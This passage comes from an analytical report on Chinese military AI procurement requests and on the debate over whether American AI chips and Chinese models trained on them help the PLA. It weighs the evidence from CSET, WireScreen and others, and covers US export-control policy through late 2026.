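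For sensing, the PLA was especially interested in the sea. Units asked for AI that could recognise submarines from sonar recordings and build 3D images of small underwater objects. They also wanted maps of ocean noise, saltiness and temperature, which affect how well sonar works. The researchers connect these requests to American submarines, which China finds hard to detect and which could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan.

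Data fusion combines information from several sensors into one picture. The simplest requests were for cleaning up a weak signal from one sensor. Others were for combining data from several sensors to locate a target, and the most ambitious were for merging images from drone cameras, thermal sensors and military, civilian and even foreign-owned satellites. This is difficult because the sensors record different things at different times and levels of detail.

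Some requests were surprisingly explicit about sensitive work. One was for a deepfake system that could put one person's face on another's body and included a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

Most budgets were small, and many units wanted delivery within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is running quick experiments and expects some to fail. Yet many requests excluded companies that had been in business for less than three years.

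#### What a request cannot prove

An RFP is evidence that a unit wanted a product, but, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that anyone built it, that it worked or that soldiers used it. Some of their classifications are also uncertain. In the requests about space, the Chinese word for "target" can mean an object to detect, and an "algorithm" may be ordinary orbital mathematics with no AI. They assumed that ocean research for the PLA had a military or security purpose, although weather forecasts and sea maps also help ships sail safely.

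They did not count requests by type, because many were vague or covered several tasks. Their statement that the PLA emphasised undersea sensing is therefore the judgement of experienced readers, not a measurement. Other researchers cannot easily check this judgement, since the documents are no longer online and the report does not cite them individually. Separately, Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has brought AI into its forces, because they lack reliable and systematic information.

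Bresnick's earlier study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), collected the obstacles to military AI described in 59 Chinese-language journal articles, written from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, he named several problems himself: dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff, and centralised command that could make decision-support software harder to use. The journal articles predate the requests and most of the recent progress in language models, so they reflect earlier worries. The requests suggest that the PLA was trying to solve some of its problems, but they don't show that it had succeeded.

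### The Foreign Affairs essay

In March 2026, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul published *China's AI Arsenal* in Foreign Affairs, which compares Chinese plans with American ones. The PLA's requests for large numbers of cheap drones resemble the Pentagon's Replicator programme, and other requests resemble the Pentagon's project to connect all the American military services through one network. The PLA also wants systems to predict social unrest abroad and manipulate what foreigners believe, which the three present as a difference from the American programmes.

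They worry most about mistakes in a crisis. If Chinese commanders rely on software that analyzes public news and social media, an enemy has a reason to flood those sources with false signals. The software might then produce a wrong assessment of the enemy's intentions, and the conflict could escalate without either side wanting it to. The warning is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that the PLA depends on such software.

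The essay also urges the Pentagon to test and buy AI faster and to work more closely with leading AI companies. It criticises the breakdown in relations between Anthropic and the US government, which had declared the company a supply chain risk.

Their claims about China's progress go further than their evidence. They write that "the PLA is delivering", but the examples that follow are drone swarms under development and robots that the military has asked manufacturers and researchers to build. A month earlier, they wrote that they had no information on how well the requested systems performed. Later in the essay, they acknowledge that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, such as classified images of weapons and recordings of radar signals.

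## Does he think American chips help China's military, and how strong is the evidence?

McFaul thinks American chips help China's military, and he has argued against selling China more of them. In April 2026 he and Bresnick wrote that PLA units adopt Chinese AI models that companies trained on American chips, and also try to buy the chips themselves. Purchasing documents are strong evidence that the PLA wants both the models and the chips, but much weaker evidence of how many chips it has received or how much it would lose without them.

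### How his position developed

McFaul's early writing on the subject treated Chinese AI as commercial competition. In a March 2025 op-ed for *Barron's*, he and Bresnick warned that DeepSeek was selling advanced models at far lower prices than American companies, according to CSET's *Chinese AI Is Following a Familiar Playbook. U.S. Firms Should Worry* (2025).

By December, McFaul and Bresnick had written an op-ed in The Hill against relaxing export controls. They cited new evidence that the Chinese military was acquiring and using American chips, according to CSET's summary, *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips, and that's a problem* (2025).

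Five days later, on 8 December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to "approved customers" in China (Boak 2025, *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*). The H200 was Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, about six times as capable as the H20, which China could already buy.

McFaul commented on the decision for BBC News. He was fairly cautious when he spoke to a Bloomberg columnist, whose article the Taipei Times (2025) carried. "It's early days," he said. He added that if the PLA was willing to work through the cybersecurity risks, it might be able to deploy highly capable AI, which would be "very worrying for American power".

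He and his colleagues later reached firmer conclusions. In February 2026, Probasco and colleagues concluded that relaxing export controls would help China develop and use military AI. In the April article, McFaul and Bresnick asked whether access to advanced American compute would help the PLA do so, and wrote that their research "suggests the answer is yes".

When McFaul said in September 2025 that the United States had a limited ability to constrain China's military modernisation, he was talking about a wide range of technologies, many of which Chinese industry makes well. Advanced chips are among the few that China still struggles to produce, so his remark applies less to them.

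### Chinese models trained on American chips

Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so once a Chinese company has trained a model on thousands of American chips, a military unit can use it without owning many chips. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFLYTEK, among others. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips.

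Some of the requests were for office work. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were closer to combat. One unit wanted DeepSeek in a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, and another wanted it for propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that would use DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent penetration".

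Other researchers have found the same interest in DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. It also reports that several defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the military, which is somewhat better evidence than a procurement request. There is also good evidence that Chinese models depend on foreign hardware. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

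McFaul and Bresnick infer that slowing China's best AI companies would also slow the PLA. This is plausible for hard tasks such as cyberattacks, but less convincing for translation or document writing. An older model can do those well enough, and the PLA can keep any model a company has already released for download. They also write that the PLA "is deploying those models", although all their examples are requests.

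They mention another link to American technology, distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies reportedly did this with American models. McFaul and Bresnick do not pursue the point, but it matters for policy because limits on chip sales would not stop a company from collecting another model's outputs over the internet.

### Requests for the chips

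McFaul and Bresnick say they have seen hundreds of PLA requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. Some, but not all, of the chips were under export controls. The article describes three requests in detail.

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. It wanted to run a DeepSeek model and an Alibaba Qwen model for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which probably means predicting how objects look to radar and heat sensors. This is the clearest of the three cases. The buyer was military and stated its purpose, and the chip had been under US controls since October 2022, according to Burgiss (2025) in *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*. The request does not show whether anyone supplied the chips. Sixteen are enough to run these models but far too few to train a leading one.

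The second request, from July 2025, was for a server with H20 chips to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest that this could be useful for modelling weapons, but the phrase is vague. The chip's legal status at the time is also uncertain, because US policy changed that month. The Trump administration had stopped H20 sales to China in April (The Hill, *Selling US-made AI chips to China sacrifices America's global standing*), and by 15 July Nvidia had announced that it could resume them (Kurtenbach 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*). McFaul and Bresnick do not give the day of the request, so it could have come before or after the change.

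The third, from July 2024, was for computing time instead of hardware. A PLA unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, equal to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year. The supplier also had to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. The A100 was under export controls by then, and McFaul and Bresnick treat the request as an attempt to reach controlled hardware through an intermediary. But a supplier could have met the request with the V100, an older and weaker chip, and the core hours do not measure how much work the unit planned to do on either chip.

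### Did the chips arrive?

In June 2026, WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, published a larger study. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found more than 540 that named particular AI chips. It found the A100 in 177 records and the H100 in 58. Some of the A100 records date from before the controls, so not all of them involve a restricted chip.

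WireScreen's records include awarded contracts as well as requests. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a computing cluster of 474 machines at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) notes that suppliers agreed to deliver chips but that the records do not document delivery. John Costello, who wrote the study, therefore went too far in saying that it showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

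Even so, some chips probably got through. Units kept buying this way for years, which would be odd if suppliers always failed to deliver, and suppliers could draw on a large illegal trade. The Wire China cited an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. The military may also get chips through civilian institutions. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Some of these buyers had military or intelligence ties.

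Export controls seem to have made chips slower and more expensive to get, without cutting off the supply. In the records, some tenders failed and suppliers ran short. Costello told the Times that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and using shell companies.

### Nvidia's argument

The best-known opponent of McFaul's position was Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's CEO. In July 2025 Huang argued that neither country's military would build on the other's technology. He said the PLA "simply can't rely on it" because the supply could be limited at any time, and that China already had plenty of computing power (interview quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*).

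The PLA's own documents contradict the idea that it avoids American chips. A chip keeps working after the seller's government bans further sales, so the threat of a cutoff is a poor reason to refuse one. A better reason is that a foreign chip might contain a hidden security weakness, and McFaul had named cybersecurity as an obstacle in December.

The evidence better supports Huang's claim that the PLA does not depend on Nvidia. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many of the documents they read require domestic technology, and that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, found that PLA-affiliated organisations were seeking and using chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. After the WireScreen study, an Nvidia spokesman said that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications".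 He also pointed out that advanced AI systems run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than appear in the records.

That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the PLA does not need 100,000 chips if DeepSeek and Alibaba train the models for it. McFaul and Bresnick do not claim that the PLA is building powerful models with American chips, though the small size of the requests would be a good objection if they did.

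### Would controls backfire?

There is also a commercial case for selling. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that sales take money from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research on the next generation of chips, and keep Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. On this view, export controls give Huawei a protected market and the revenue to catch up. Huang likewise said restrictions would speed up China's push to make its own chips.

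McFaul and Bresnick do not answer this in their April article. They say that the economic trade-offs and China's drive for self-sufficiency are important, but set them aside to focus on the PLA. They conclude that stronger restrictions may be costly for industry, but that inaction "risks far graver consequences" for national security. They do not estimate the cost or the consequences, so the article supports one premise of the case for controls but does not show that the security benefits outweigh the costs.

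Bresnick gave a fuller reply on his own two months later, in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026). He argues that Beijing decided over a decade ago to end its dependence on foreign chips and will keep subsidising its own whatever Washington does, but that Chinese companies want the best American chips in the meantime. He says Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Selling American chips to China therefore helps it through the years when it is weakest.

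China's conduct supports part of this. Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and it hesitated to let companies import the H200 at all. With such limits, China is unlikely to become dependent on American chips. But the hesitation also suggests that Chinese officials think American imports would hurt domestic chipmakers, which is close to what ITIF says. The disagreement is about whether export controls slow Chinese AI more than they speed up Chinese chipmaking, which McFaul's procurement documents cannot settle.

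Bresnick also discusses the limits of controls more openly than the joint article does. He calls them a "delaying tactic" and notes that several military uses of AI, particularly recognising objects in images, do not necessarily need advanced chips. He found no sign that American companies were supplying the PLA directly, but thinks third-party distributors probably were.

### US policy since December 2025

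The Commerce Department issued rules for H200 sales in January 2026. They cap exports to China at half of sales to American customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that cap at about 890,000 chips in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. Chinese buyers must also show that they will not use the chips for military purposes, according to a Reuters report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. IAPS doubts that anyone can enforce this. McFaul's research is a reason to share that doubt, since a civilian company can honestly promise not to use a chip for military work and then release a model that the PLA adopts.

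The sales were slow to happen. In mid-June, Bresnick wrote that China had still not approved H200 imports.

Congress was meanwhile considering tighter limits. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require the Commerce Department to certify that exported chips would not help adversaries' militaries and would let Congress block sales. The bill had not passed either chamber by June. McFaul and Bresnick published their article on 20 April, two days before the committee was due to discuss another package of bills, and did not endorse any of them by name.

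The biggest tightening was a November rule on remote access. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule would stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba had been training models this way.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units on an official scale of chip performance, or roughly 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception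 for many American-owned buyers. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

The rule mainly affects the first of McFaul and Bresnick's two routes, because it limits the foreign computing power that Chinese companies can use to train models. It will do less to stop PLA units from renting time on chips already inside China, as some of the units in WireScreen's records did. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, also sees a remaining weakness in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are filling data centres with American chips while keeping close ties to China. The Commerce Department's announcement does not mention CSET's research, and there is no public evidence that McFaul influenced the rule.

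### The promised studies

In April, McFaul and Bresnick promised follow-up studies on the PLA's purchases of language models and its requests for compute. These do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The closest new report on CSET's list, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, came out in September 2026 and covers chip smuggling and ways to verify where chips are. Outsiders therefore still cannot check how many of the "hundreds" of requests named controlled chips, how many chips each unit wanted, or how often a request led to a contract.
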